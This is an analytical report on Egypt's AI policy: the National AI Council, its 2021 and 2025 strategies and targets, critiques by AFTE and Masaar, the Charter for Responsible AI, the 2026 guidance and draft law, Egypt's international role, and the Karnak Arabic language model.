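# Egypt's AI Council, National AI Strategies and Charter for Responsible AI

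## The National AI Council and the strategies of 2021 and 2025

Egypt's central government, mostly through one ministry, sets the country's policy on artificial intelligence. The cabinet set up the National Council for Artificial Intelligence in November 2019. The council, chaired by the Minister of Communications and Information Technology, writes the national AI strategy and supervises its execution. It has produced two strategies so far. President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi launched the first in 2021, and the second covers 2025 to 2030. Egypt also has a non-binding Charter for Responsible AI, which dates from 2023, and its AI law was still a draft in December 2026.

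In the first strategy, the National Council for Artificial Intelligence defined a national AI strategy as a "set of synchronized government policies" that aim to maximize the benefits of AI and minimize its costs for the economy and society, usually over three to ten years. Such a strategy is not a statute and gives citizens no claim in court. Its force depends on the budgets, instructions and laws that follow it.

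### Who runs the council

The cabinet under Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly approved the council on 21 November 2019. According to Egypt Today's *Cabinet approves establishing national artificial intelligence council* (2019), the council answers to the cabinet, and its members include other ministers and heads of public bodies alongside the chair. Besides the strategy, the cabinet gave it authority to work with regional and international organisations and to choose AI applications for public services. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, describes the council as a partnership of government institutions, academics and people from leading companies.

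The same person therefore supervises the strategy as chair of the council and carries out much of it as head of the ministry. The ministry's Applied Innovation Center, founded in 2020, builds AI systems for the government. The OECD (2024), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reported in its *Artificial Intelligence Review of Egypt* that the centre is seen as the strategy's primary implementation arm. Holding both roles probably makes coordination easier, but it also means that when the council judges progress, it is largely judging its own chair's ministry.

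On 14 January 2026 the cabinet expanded the council's remit and renamed it the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, Quantum Computing, and Emerging Technologies. According to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt’s cabinet approves state land disposal rules, expands AI council mandate*, the cabinet wanted legal and ethical frameworks for a broader range of technologies, including biotechnology, and hoped to support start-ups and make Egypt more competitive. Middle East AI News' *Egypt adds quantum computing to AI council mandate* reported that the council's duties now include reviewing international agreements and recommending training programmes, and that Amr Talaat remained chair.

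By 12 March the minister was Raafat Hindi, who was still chair in the autumn. Cairo Governorate's *Egypt advances AI strategy, digital governance* (2026) reports that Hindi announced the results of the first meeting under the new mandate. The council had approved an executive plan for the second strategy, with 56 sub-indicators to track it. El-Sisi had launched that roughly six-year strategy about fourteen months earlier, in January 2025.

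### The first strategy

Writers give the first strategy different dates because it was developed in stages. The ministry did preparatory work with the Ministry of Higher Education and Scientific Research in 2019, which may be why the OECD refers to a 2019 strategy. The first phase of the work began in 2020, and Zawya carried remarks from that year in which Talaat already put the council in charge of implementation. The UN's regional commission for Western Asia lists the document under January 2021 in its catalogue entry, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). El-Sisi publicly launched the strategy in May 2021. The July 2021 date probably refers only to the posting of the full English text, a guess based on the file name.

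The strategy had four pillars. The first, AI for government, called for ministries to automate procedures and use AI in decision-making. The second, AI for development, covered projects in agriculture and water, healthcare, Arabic language processing, economic planning, and manufacturing and infrastructure. The third, human capacity, covered public awareness, school and university education, and professional training. Under the fourth, external relations, Egypt would represent African and Arab positions in international bodies. For the first phase, which was to end in 2022, the council set modest aims. It would train graduates and professionals, and run pilot projects in government to test whether AI was useful there. Developing an AI industry would come later, under an operational plan that had not yet been written.

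The second strategy, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), gives the government's own account of the results. The Applied Innovation Center developed systems for agriculture, health and the courts, including a speech recogniser for Egyptian Arabic that produces court minutes. The council says the recogniser is 94.1% accurate, which it calls the highest accuracy in the world for the dialect, but does not name the test. The state also acquired a computer with 68 GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. This is enough for research and pilot projects, but the computer is far smaller than the ones companies use to train the largest models.

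The longest part of the list covers education and training. Universities opened more AI faculties, the state founded the Egypt University of Informatics, and the ministry set up training programmes ranging from lessons for fourth graders to master's degrees from foreign universities. Egypt also became chair of African and Arab working groups on AI and accepted the OECD's AI principles. Nearly all the entries on the list are things founded, bought or joined. The council does not report how much time the court transcriber saved or how many trainees found work in AI.

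The OECD review, based on interviews in 2022, found that the ministry had "commendably managed" the collaboration between ministries and other parties in designing the strategy. It also found no dedicated national funding programme for AI, and judged that the centre's projects could not grow far without one. Skilled people were leaving for jobs abroad, in part because Egypt offered few prospects in research.

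### Why a second strategy

In its 2021 strategy, the council divided AI into narrow systems, each able to do one task, and general AI, which it regarded as confined to science-fiction films. Large language models learn to read and write from large amounts of text, and a single model can translate, summarize, tutor or draft legal documents. In the 2025 strategy, the council wrote that the arrival of these models at the end of 2022 had completely changed the path and pace of the industry.

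The council concluded from this that large models put all players "on the same playing field again", so a country that had missed the earlier rounds could still compete. Large models were even more central to an earlier version of the plan. Its superseded executive summary, which remains in the published file, gives the mission as building an AI industry "based on National Arabic Large Models". The final wording drops that phrase but keeps the same six pillars, and the vision statement still includes a national model.

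Those six pillars hold 21 initiatives.

| Pillar | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Governance | National regulatory system for AI; regional and global dialogues |
| Technology | National foundation models; research funding; AI patents |
| Data | Governance standards; Arabic data sets by sector; open data and data exchange; privacy and security |
| Infrastructure | Domestic data centres; cloud and supercomputers; 5G and fibre; data centre sustainability |
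| Ecosystem | Investment climate; links between industry and universities; start-up support; public awareness |
| Talent | Senior experts; academic alliances abroad; cross-discipline courses; professional certification |

Each initiative has actions with deliverables, some of which are much firmer than others. The deliverables for the regulatory system are a centre for responsible AI, detailed guidelines for the Charter, an AI law with its bylaws, and a regulator. Those for public awareness include articles and posts with engagement reports, and one of the formal objectives is "positive social media discussion".

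The national model is the most ambitious item in the plan. The Applied Innovation Center is to open a department for large models, recruit and train staff, install computing equipment, collect data for priority uses, and then fine-tune a model for Arabic in particular sectors. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, so although the council speaks of an indigenous model, the plan allows the center to start from someone else's base model, which is far cheaper than training one from scratch. The ministry's Karnak model is the result so far.

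### Where the targets come from

Unusually, the second strategy gives reasons for many of its numbers. The reasons appear in brief remarks under a chart of goals and in a few footnotes, and they are worth checking.

| Target for 2030 | Basis the council gives |
|---|---|
| 7.7% of GDP | Footnote to a PwC study on AI in the Middle East |
| 30,000 AI specialists | Austria (318) and Germany (4,917), in proportion to Egypt's population |
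| 250 AI companies | Austria (195) and Ireland (221) |
| AI in use at 10% of businesses | Austria (8.83%) and Ireland (7.88%) |
| 6,000 AI publications a year | Double the current number |
| National AI fund of $430–860 million | 0.1–0.15% of GDP, the rate in countries trying to catch up |
| Capacity score of 81.7 out of 100 | The council's projection from a score of 43.6 |

The same document sets a goal of 20th place on a global AI index within five years, which explains the choice of Austria and Ireland as models. The council took the figures for both countries from a list of the top 20 in the Global AI Index, a ranking by the British company Tortoise Media. The company and business targets therefore roughly match what a country near the bottom of that list had in 2023. They are not based on an estimate of what Egyptian firms need or what the Egyptian market could support.

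The strategy uses its GDP figure, 7.7%, for two different quantities. Among the strategic goals, it is the share of GDP that the whole information and communications technology (ICT) sector can reach by 2030. In the chart of goals near the end, it is the contribution of AI. The sector's share includes telephone companies and software houses whether or not they use AI, while AI's contribution would include the extra output of farms, banks and hospitals that produce more because of it. The footnote cites the consultancy PwC and links to a file about the economic impact of AI, so the second reading is probably the original one. Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* also describes the figure as AI's contribution, and puts the sum at $42.7 billion. The entry in the OECD's online policy catalogue, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*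 (2026), gives both readings, referring to the ICT sector in the summary and to "artificial intelligence and digital services" in the body of the text.

In 2021 the council cited a PwC forecast of an AI contribution of about 7.5% by 2030. It called that figure conservative for a country with Egypt's capabilities and made exceeding it a main purpose of the strategy. The target set in 2025 is 7.7%. If that number comes from PwC, the council's goal is now roughly the forecast it had planned to beat.

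The current number of AI specialists is unclear. On one page, their number doubles to 30,000, which implies about 15,000 now. The remarks under the chart give the current number as 1,401, so reaching 30,000 would require a 21-fold increase. Both figures could be correct if the first includes everyone with some AI training and the second only recognised experts, but the council defines neither group.

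The stated method does not lead to 30,000 either. Scaled up to Egypt's population, Germany's 4,917 specialists come to fewer than 7,000 and Austria's 318 to about 4,000. The council attributes the increase to the industry's growth to 250 companies, but each would then have to employ about 114 specialists on average, which would be difficult in a sector made up largely of start-ups.

The fund's figures have a smaller flaw of the same kind. If $430 million is 0.1% of GDP, then the upper figure of $860 million is 0.2%, not 0.15%, which would be $645 million. The target for 36% of the public to have access to AI products in daily life, which is footnoted to an Ipsos opinion survey, also appears in the chart as 36% who "acknowledge AI development". Acknowledgement is an opinion measured by polling, whereas access is something a government or phone company can provide.

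The council's staff built the capacity score from 89 indicators, which they selected from several international indices and sorted under the six pillars. On this scale, which the council marks as preliminary, Egypt scores 43.6, the lowest of the seven countries rated. Turkey scores 45.2, Brazil 47.2, the United Arab Emirates 56.9, Saudi Arabia 63.6, South Korea 86.1 and China 89.1. Egypt is to reach 55.1 after one year, 68.4 after three and 81.7 after five, which would put it above the current scores of both Gulf states and close to South Korea's. The scores don't correspond closely to places in the global ranking. The Emirates ranked 20th with a score of 56.9, while Egypt's projection pairs the same rank with 81.7, perhaps because the council expects other countries to improve as well.

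The targets can still be useful, since a government may well set a round number to get its ministries moving. But a later claim that Egypt has met its goal for specialists or GDP will mean little unless the council first defines what it is measuring.

### The case for a state-led plan, and AFTE's objections

The council's best argument is that AI in Egypt depends on things no single company has reason to supply. A start-up that wants to sell a medical assistant in Egyptian Arabic needs data in that dialect, hospital records it may lawfully use, computing power and trained staff. Each is expensive, and much of the benefit of supplying it would go to competitors. The council lists poor data and inadequate research infrastructure among the weaknesses, and the OECD review confirms that Egypt lacks local cloud providers and access to computing power. On this view, if the state does not act, Egyptians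 will use foreign AI systems that handle their dialect badly, and the data and profits will leave the country.

The council also considers the American path, in which basic technology comes first and applications follow, suitable for rich countries with strong science. China started from what its industries needed and worked from the top down, and the council calls it the best case to study for countries that want to overtake others with a longer history in AI. Moawad (2026) reported in *MCIT* that the ministry has since told the Senate's Defense and National Security Committee that AI security is part of digital sovereignty and of the protection of critical infrastructure. In September 2026, Hindi emphasised the more commercial aims of investment in data centres, local technology and specialised jobs for young people.

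The argument from missing public goods is sound but limited, and the OECD's praise for the ministry suggests that the ministry can coordinate. The comparison with China is weaker because, by the council's own account, China has the highest dedicated government spending on AI development in the world, whereas the OECD found no dedicated programme in Egypt. The planned national fund is meant to address that gap, and much of the case for state direction depends on whether the fund is financed.

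In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt*, published on 3 July 2026, the Egyptian rights group Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE) accepts that the state should govern AI but objects to how it has done so. Its first complaint is about who wrote the strategies. The council named the experts behind the first strategy, most of them technocrats, but named none for the second. AFTE found that the consultations included companies, government institutions and international initiatives, but not parliament or civil society. The government's description differs only partly. The OECD catalogue entry, submitted by Egypt's national contact point, lists "public consultation" among the methods used, but its explanation mentions only government, business, academia and the technical community.

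AFTE also asks what justified expanding into so many new sectors, including justice, energy, transport and tourism, when nobody had shown how AI performed in the earlier ones. It overstates the contrast by limiting the first strategy to education, agriculture, health and water. That strategy also covered manufacturing and economic planning, and the government was already using AI to transcribe court hearings. AFTE's main objection still holds, because the OECD review assessed Egypt against the OECD's principles rather than testing whether the pilots worked, and the council's own account of the first strategy is a list of milestones.

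The sharpest criticism concerns two uses on the council's list of possible applications. One is assessing claims in litigation on the basis of case law. The other is processing public opinion through sentiment analysis, in which software sorts what people write by the attitude it expresses. AFTE considers the first a threat to fair trials unless the government explains what decisions will follow from the software's output. It fears that the second would become a surveillance tool in a country where the authorities already control public opinion in various ways. The strategy does not prove that the government intends this, since companies use the same technique to read customer complaints. But the list sets no limits on the use of sentiment analysis, and AFTE is right that a general commitment to human rights gives an affected person nothing to invoke.

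One of AFTE's weaker criticisms is that the government issued guidelines on generative AI in 2026 without similar rules for neural networks. Large language models are neural networks, so the gap is smaller than AFTE suggests. AFTE welcomes the insistence in both strategies that AI should serve people, and it considers the publications target sensible because universities can produce papers sooner than ministries can rebuild services. It recommends a standing public dialogue, criteria for success in each sector, and clear rules on liability in any future law.

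AFTE records no official reply. At its September meeting, the council considered related questions, including a guide for public bodies that buy AI systems and a policy on their use of generative AI, as the newspaper Al-Dostor reported in *مصر تعتمد تقرير إنجازات الذكاء الاصطناعي للنصف الأول من 2026* (2026) ("Egypt approves AI achievements report for the first half of 2026"). The article does not connect them with AFTE's paper.

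The strategies are good evidence of what the government wants and of how its priorities moved from pilot projects in 2021 to a national language model and data centres in 2025. They don't reliably show whether the plans were carried out, because the council wrote the targets in advance and compiled the list of its own past achievements. When Egypt's contact point filed the catalogue entry in February 2026, it described yearly monitoring through the 89 indicators but answered "No" when asked whether anyone had evaluated the strategy. The achievements report that the council approved in September is of some use, but a new capacity score to compare with the 55.1 planned for the first year would be more useful.

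## The Charter for Responsible AI, the draft AI law and Egypt's part in international rules

The Charter is the government's main statement of how people should build and use AI in Egypt. AFTE's complaint that general commitments give affected people nothing to invoke applies most directly to it. The council adopted the Charter on 19 April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and announced it at its seventh meeting, according to Egypt Innovate's *Egypt launches responsible AI charter*.

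The National Council for AI's *Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI* (2023) is five pages long, with 13 general guidelines for everyone and 16 implementation guidelines, mainly for whoever develops, deploys or manages a system. The council labels each guideline with the principle it serves: human-centeredness, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, or security and safety. The labels are not much help, since ten guidelines come under accountability and only three under transparency. No implementation guideline is labeled human-centeredness, the principle about citizens' well-being. Consent to the use of personal data comes under security, and foreign companies' respect for religious norms comes under fairness.

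The council gives two purposes for the document. The first is a "soft launch" that lets citizens "expect and demand the best" from AI and makes organisations aware of the ethical questions. The second is to signal Egypt's readiness to investors and to the bodies that rank countries on AI. Publication alone achieves much of the second purpose, but the first takes longer because citizens need somebody to take their demands to.

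### What the guidelines require

Users have a "fundamental right" to know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as an automated call centre, the council's example. The right covers conversations, so it would not obviously help a person whose file a program scores without speaking to them. Another guideline partly fills that gap: anyone harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge the outcome, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. A customer refused a loan, for instance, could learn that the model had counted a short employment history against them. The council does not say who would hear the challenge or how soon they must answer.

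Two guidelines deal with responsibility. Under "final human determination", people make the decisions and can modify, stop or retire a system. The system's owner chooses who holds that power. The other guideline gives AI systems no legal personality, so responsibility always rests with a person or an organisation. A hospital, for example, could not blame its diagnostic software as it might blame an employee. But the Charter does not divide the blame between the hospital and the software's developer, which is often the harder dispute. AFTE also worries that human oversight will become a formality, with officials signing whatever the machine recommends.

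The most demanding rule applies to foreign companies, which must train their models on local data relevant to the Egyptian market, test them before launch, and follow "local customs and religious and social traditions and norms". The data requirement makes sense because a medical model trained on patients elsewhere may do worse on Egyptians. However, an Egyptian start-up that adapts a foreign base model has the same problem, and the local-data rule does not cover it. The customs requirement is vague enough to apply to anything from a chatbot's manners to its answers about religion or politics, so a cautious company would probably block more than the council intended.

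The government must carry out an impact assessment before each of its own projects. The ministry should commission and supervise these assessments and report on them periodically to the council, which the ministry's own minister chairs.

### A court transcriber under the Charter

The assessment has seven questions, and the speech recogniser that produces court minutes is a good system to try them on. The answers in the last column are hypothetical.

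| The Charter's question | What it means for a court transcriber | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI the best way to solve the problem? | Compare it with more clerks or plain audio recording | A recording is cheaper and more reliable |
| Is there enough good data? | Recordings of real hearings with correct transcripts | The developers used mostly television speech |
| Is the underlying process sound? | Someone checks the minutes, and lawyers can correct them | Nobody has time to check |
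| What does it cost, including lost jobs? | Computing, maintenance, checking, clerks' work | The savings depend on dismissing the checkers |
| What is the social impact? | Judges and lawyers rely on the minutes | Errors hurt people without lawyers most |
| What is the environmental impact? | Electricity for the servers | The ministry has no estimate |
| Is the data diverse enough? | Regional accents, older witnesses, poor microphones | Accuracy falls sharply for southern speakers |

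If the council's accuracy figure of 94.1% is a share of words, an hour of speech at 120 words a minute would contain about 425 errors. Most would be harmless, but Egyptian Arabic often marks a negative with short sounds around the verb. For example, *shuftu* means "I saw him" and *ma shuftush* means "I didn't see him". A witness's denial can therefore depend on two syllables, and the average accuracy does not show how often the software misses them.

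Under the Charter, a project can go ahead only if its benefits outweigh its costs, including when compared with doing the job without AI. But the ministry supervises this project, and the ministry's own Applied Innovation Center built the system. If several of the answers are bad and officials ignore the Charter and approve the project anyway, they break no law. There is no fine, no outside inspector and no duty to publish the answers. A defendant with faulty minutes could quote the guideline on challenging outcomes, but the judge would not have to apply it, so the defendant would depend on ordinary court procedure. AFTE points to a stronger basis, the fair-trial guarantee of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds Egypt. But that guarantee predates such software by decades and doesn't specify how a court should treat a disputed machine transcript.

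The questions are still sensible, and a conscientious official could use them to stop a bad project. The one about broken processes is particularly good because the council warns that AI will only amplify the inefficiency. The stakes are also rising. In September 2026 Al-Dostor listed a "smart judicial assistant" among the results of the first half of the year, along with more than 40 AI applications in government and banking. If an assistant helps assess the merits of a case, its mistakes will be harder to spot than a wrong word in the minutes.

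### Reception and the promised reviews

Outside readers have mostly welcomed the Charter. The International Science Council (2026), which represents scientific organisations, described it as a comprehensive ethical and regulatory framework, although "regulatory" is too strong a word for a text without penalties. The legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) treated the Charter as a sign of Egypt's commitment to responsible AI, but noted that Egypt still had no specific AI laws and that general rules on data and consumers applied instead.

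*The new 'Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI'*, published by the Egyptian AI company Synapse Analytics a month after the launch, was more critical. In it, Yacoub called the charter a commendable milestone but expected trouble with interpretation and enforcement, because developers and users could read the loose wording differently and Egypt often takes a long time to put new technology rules into effect. Yacoub also mistakenly counted six principles, including international cooperation, instead of the council's five, which lends some support to the concern about interpretation.

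The council expected to review the Charter every year and to hold a public consultation before each revision. Three annual reviews were due by April 2026, but no revised version appears to have been published, and AFTE was still citing version 1.0 in July 2026. AFTE found no information on any consultations or who took part, though it gives the review interval as two years, which does not match the Charter. The council may have reviewed the text privately and left it unchanged, but there is no public evidence that it did.

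### The guidance of 2026 and the unfinished law

The council published three new documents on 14 March 2026 instead of a second version. The first is a guide to the National AI Governance Framework, the council's name for all its AI rules and policies. The second contains guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI, and the third covers generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound. The new Egyptian Center for Responsible Artificial Intelligence prepared the first two, according to Digital Policy Alert. The centre and the guidelines carry out part of the second strategy's plans for regulation, but the law and the regulator are still missing.

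The guide sorts AI systems by risk. Middle East AI News' *Egypt publishes AI governance framework & GenAI guidelines* sets out the four tiers:

- **Red:** prohibited systems, which pose an unacceptable risk to sovereignty or fundamental rights.
- **Orange:** high-risk systems, including critical infrastructure and biometrics, which must pass a "dual check".
- **Yellow:** limited-risk systems such as chatbots and deepfakes, which need transparency and labels.
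- **Green:** ordinary low-risk software, under a voluntary code.

The government's entry in the OECD catalogue, *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026), describes the dual check as an ethical impact assessment plus a technical audit. Middle East AI News describes it as one check before launch and further oversight afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, and either would improve on the Charter's single assessment at the start. But the catalogue entry marks the guide as non-binding, so its prohibitions are only strong recommendations. Middle East AI News expects enforcement to follow, but that is only a forecast.

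The guidelines for trustworthy AI are more practical. CADE's *Egypt publishes national guidelines for trustworthy and responsible AI* distinguishes the framework, which defines what to regulate, from the guidelines, which give developers and compliance officers methods, metrics and checklists for doing it. The guidelines cover an AI system from design to retirement. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Egypt National Guidelines for Trustworthy and Responsible AI* (2026), they also include self-assessments to prepare organisations for future regulation. Companies do not have to disclose the results. The generative AI guidelines deal with misinformation, deepfakes, invented answers and bias, with specific advice for education and public information.

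More non-binding rules were in preparation in the autumn. The council's 2026 work plan already included guidance on AI for children, and in September the council reviewed a separate Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI for Children. Al-Dostor reported that the charter is meant to reduce harmful content, exploitation, bias and invasions of privacy while still using AI for learning and creativity. The policy on generative AI in government bodies, which was on the same agenda, follows instructions from the president. The guide to buying AI systems could have the most practical effect because, without a new law, a ministry can write the guide's terms into a contract and withhold payment from a supplier that breaks them.

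The general AI law has been close to completion for a long time. By May 2024 Amira Saber, a member of parliament, had put forward a 24-article bill. In the second strategy, in January 2025, the council described the government's own law as nearly finished. In August 2025 the head of the House communications committee announced that the government had prepared a new draft. On 3 November 2026 Heba El-Sayed reported that officials were still working on the final wording, in *مصر تعتزم إصدار قانون خاص بالذكاء الاصطناعى لتنظيم استخداماته وحوكمته* (2026) ("Egypt intends to issue an AI law to regulate its uses and governance"). The word "new" suggests that the government rewrote the text at least once. A rewrite would also explain why, in March 2026, the council expected experience with the framework to inform a law it had described as nearly finished fourteen months earlier.

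Until the draft AI law passes, Egypt relies on general laws, including those on data protection and cybercrime. El-Sayed also lists laws on consumer protection, telecommunications and intellectual property. One of the few existing provisions that mention AI, in a 2022 law on financial technology, covers the use of AI to process consumers' data.

On 22 November 2026, Bassam al-Sawaf, a House member from the Egyptian Social Democratic Party, proposed a separate bill on digital education and uses of AI. As Rania Nabil reported in *مشروع قانون أمام البرلمان بشأن تنظيم التعليم الرقمي واستخدامات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) ("Bill before parliament on digital education and uses of AI"), the explanatory memorandum argues for less rote learning, earlier programming lessons, and simulations for medical and engineering students. The bill would also open schools and universities to products from Egyptian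 software companies. Passing this education bill would not give Egypt the general AI law that the government has been drafting.

### Whether guidance should come before law

The case for starting with guidance is that regulators learn what to regulate. On 23 November 2026 Hindi told the Senate about three planned AI tools for public finance, to forecast revenue, predict economic indicators and find unusual spending. According to Veto's *وزير الاتصالات أمام الشيوخ* (2026) ("Communications minister before the Senate"), the ministry proposes to run them as pilots, measure the results before expanding them, and study what legislation each stage needs. A trial of the spending tool might show, for example, that the law must specify who may see an alert about a ministry's accounts. In July Hindi had also announced work with the UN on a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing AI, according to El-Sayed's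 *وزير الاتصالات* (2026) ("Communications minister").

Some politicians want Egypt to legislate on AI faster. In the same week as the Senate debate, Osama Madkour called for quicker passage of a law on AI in government administration, according to Al-Shorouk's *النائب أسامة مدكور يطالب بالإسراع في إصدار تشريع متكامل* (2026) ("Osama Madkour calls for faster passage of comprehensive legislation"). A day later, Al-Shorouk reported that Sahar Nasr had asked for a legal and institutional framework for AI.

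The Egyptian digital rights group Masaar opposes a general AI law for now, though it is also dissatisfied with voluntary rules. Masaar's *Sectoral Governance of AI as an Alternative to a Comprehensive Law* gives seven reasons for opposing such a law. Hospitals, banks and newspapers need different rules. Fixed definitions go out of date. International summits put pressure on the government to pass a law for show. Egypt has left earlier technology laws unenforced or used them to restrict rights. A general law could also conflict with existing ones, give mass surveillance a legal basis, and impose costs on start-ups that large companies can absorb.

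Masaar proposes binding rules for each sector on top of a common minimum that includes a right to object and appeal and a ban on large-scale facial recognition. Low-impact systems would require only registration and disclosure, while high-impact systems would require independent review, an emergency shutdown mechanism and guaranteed compensation for people they harm.

This is a change of emphasis from March 2025, when Masaar's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Egypt* called regulation an urgent necessity and set out tests for the government's bill. Under those tests, the law should state its main duties itself, leave little to later regulations and give no executive body a blanket exemption. They will still be useful when the bill reaches parliament. One reason for waiting has since weakened, because the government issued the data protection law's long-delayed regulations in November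 2025. If the state cannot be trusted to write one good AI law, it is also unclear why it would write six good sets of sector rules instead. Masaar partly concedes this, since it expects civil society to press for its proposals through shadow reports and parallel consultations before the state adopts any of them.

Delaying an AI law is easier to defend for private products than for the state's own systems. A premature law could well stifle a small company, and consumer law already gives its customers some protection. But even without a general AI law, the cabinet could order ministries to publish their impact assessments and answer complaints. The courts and ministries are already using AI, and the lessons officials draw for a later bill will not help someone harmed by one of these systems next year.

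### Egypt in international bodies

In the Charter, the council claims a leading role in drafting AI ethics guidelines at the OECD, UNESCO, the G20 and a UN expert group on autonomous weapons. It also says that Egypt leads teams in the African Union and the Arab League. Egypt has joined and chaired many international groups, but establishing whether it shaped their texts would require drafts, written proposals or records of amendments.

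In 2021 Egypt became the first Arab and African country to adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI. By adhering, Egypt publicly committed to non-binding principles and gave the OECD a basis for reviewing its policy. The OECD had already adopted the principles in 2019, so Egypt's adherence does not show that it helped write them.

UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics dates from November 2021. Egypt accepted it together with the other member states, so acceptance does not set Egypt apart. UNESCO recommendations are not treaties and states don't ratify them, although AFTE writes that Egypt ratified this one. UNESCO has also assessed Egypt's readiness for AI, and Digital Watch's *Egypt launches AI readiness report with EU support* says the assessment covers law, policy, institutions and technology. The newspaper Egyptian Gazette reported that in March 2026 Hindi presented a training programme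 with UNESCO for Egyptian institutions and for Arab and African partners. Training other countries' officials may spread Egyptian ideas more effectively than holding a chair does, but it is too early to tell.

Egypt chaired the African Union's working group on AI before the Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in 2024, so it could plausibly have had some influence on the strategy. A chair sets agendas and can decide which draft the members discuss first, but may also spend most of the time reconciling other people's proposals. The council does not identify any passage that Egypt wrote. It is also unclear whether Egypt has influenced African rules more than they have influenced Egypt. AFTE cites a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asks governments, including Egypt's, to make AI consistent with the African Charter.

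In January 2026 Egypt hosted the Arab League session at which communications ministers decided to form a permanent committee on AI and emerging technologies. The committee first met at the Egyptian ministry in May. At its second meeting, in Tunisia on 31 July, Egypt won the chairs of two of the six working groups, those on AI governance and quantum computing. Egypt Independent's *Egypt wins chairmanship of AI governance, quantum computing working groups* (2026) repeated the state news agency's view that this reflects Arab trust in Egypt. It at least shows that Egypt can bring governments together and win a vote, though each group also has two deputy chairs from other states. The governance group still has to develop its guidance framework and work out how to put an existing Arab charter on AI ethics into effect.

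The UN claim is the hardest to assess. The council does not state what Egypt proposed in the group on autonomous weapons. The Charter's guideline on military AI supports continued international work on guidelines for responsible use, but it does not call for a treaty or a ban and sets no rules for Egypt's own forces. The General Assembly adopted its March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy civilian AI systems without a vote, so its adoption is weak evidence of any one country's position.

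International influence on Egypt's rules is well documented. The council lists the OECD, UNESCO, the World Health Organization, the EU and several governments, including Singapore's and Britain's, among the sources of the Charter. The 2026 framework adds technical standards and the G7's Hiroshima Process on advanced AI. The Arab governance group's framework will be a better test of Egypt's own contribution to international rules. For instance, if it includes the rule that foreign companies must train on local data, that would be some evidence that Egypt helped draft it, because the rule is so distinctive.

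## Arabic language models, research centres and measured progress

The ministry launched Karnak, Egypt's national language model, in February 2026. Anyone can download and test it, and by April, teams in Qatar and Abu Dhabi had published scores for it.

### Why Arabic is hard for software

Arabic forms words by fitting consonants into patterns, and writers usually leave out the short vowels. The letters *ktb* can stand for *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kutiba* ("it was written") or *kutub* ("books"), so a program has to choose from the context. Programs also have less text to learn from in Arabic than in English. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a report on Qatar's national model, puts Arabic at about 0.5% of web content and English at roughly 46%, although more than 400 million people speak Arabic.

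According to *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from Abu Dhabi, much of the Arabic on the web is classical, religious or news prose. That is the wrong kind of text for a chatbot, because Egyptians chat in a dialect with its own grammar and no standard spelling, and some of them type it in Latin letters.

Take the Egyptian sentence *wi-ma-katabu-ha-l-na-sh*, "and they didn't write it for us". In Arabic script it is a single word, وماكتبوهالناش.

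| Part | *wi* | *ma ... sh* | *katab* | *u* | *ha* | *l* | *na* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | and | not | wrote | they | it | for | us |

Before a language model can process a sentence, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. Common English words are usually one piece each. A tokenizer trained on little Egyptian Arabic might cut this word into *w*, *ma*, *ktb*, *wha*, *ln* and *ash*. Six pieces is not many, but the cuts are in the wrong places. *Wha* joins the end of "they" to "it", and *ln*, a fragment of "for us", is also the standard Arabic word for "will not". If the list lacks these short pieces, the tokenizer may split the word into single bytes, turning its 13 letters into 26 pieces. More pieces make answers slower and more expensive, and less text fits into the model at once.

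### How the Applied Innovation Center made Karnak

The Applied Innovation Center started from a finished model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, according to the center's model card, *Karnak*. The Chinese company Alibaba had released this model for others to use and modify. It has about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but uses only about 3 billion of them for each piece of text. It could already follow instructions and read some Arabic.

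The centre first made the model deeper by adding layers, which process text in sequence. Extra layers give the model more capacity to relate distant parts of a passage. The additions brought Karnak to about 41 billion parameters. Some websites list 180 billion, but the model card contradicts this. Developers often create new layers by copying existing ones, but the card does not describe the centre's method.

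The centre also changed the tokenizer so that it splits Arabic into fewer tokens. Each new token needs its own set of numbers inside the model, and these are of little use until training adjusts them. The Jais team kept its base model's tokenizer because about a quarter of the text used to train that tokenizer was already Arabic.

The centre then continued Karnak's pre-training, in which the model reads text and repeatedly predicts the next piece. With enough Egyptian examples, it would learn to expect *sh* at the end of the sentence above, because *ma* begins a negative. The centre trained it on both Arabic and English, probably in part because models retrained on one language tend to lose older skills. Finally, the centre fine-tuned Karnak on example requests paired with good responses.

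The card describes the training data only as high-quality and filtered, so outsiders cannot tell how much Egyptian dialect was in Karnak's training data. It also recommends staying within 20,000 tokens, the pieces of text a model processes. Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) gives the limit of a rival 34-billion-parameter model from Abu Dhabi as 256,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words. At the same ratio, Karnak's recommended limit is roughly 15,000 words, enough for a contract but not for a long court file.

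The centre has used Alibaba's Qwen models more than once. *Karnak 6B v1.0*, a copy of a model card posted by NightPrince, describes a smaller Karnak based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The centre based *AIC-1* on a 32-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 generation.

### Whether Karnak ranks highest

The ministry's claim appears in *Egypt Launches National AI Language Model As Global Leaders Gather in Cairo* (2026), a press release from ITIDA, the state's IT industry agency. The release describes Karnak as the highest-ranking Arabic model in two size classes, 30–40 billion and 70–80 billion parameters, but does not name the ranking. One model cannot belong to both classes, so the centre probably had two versions.

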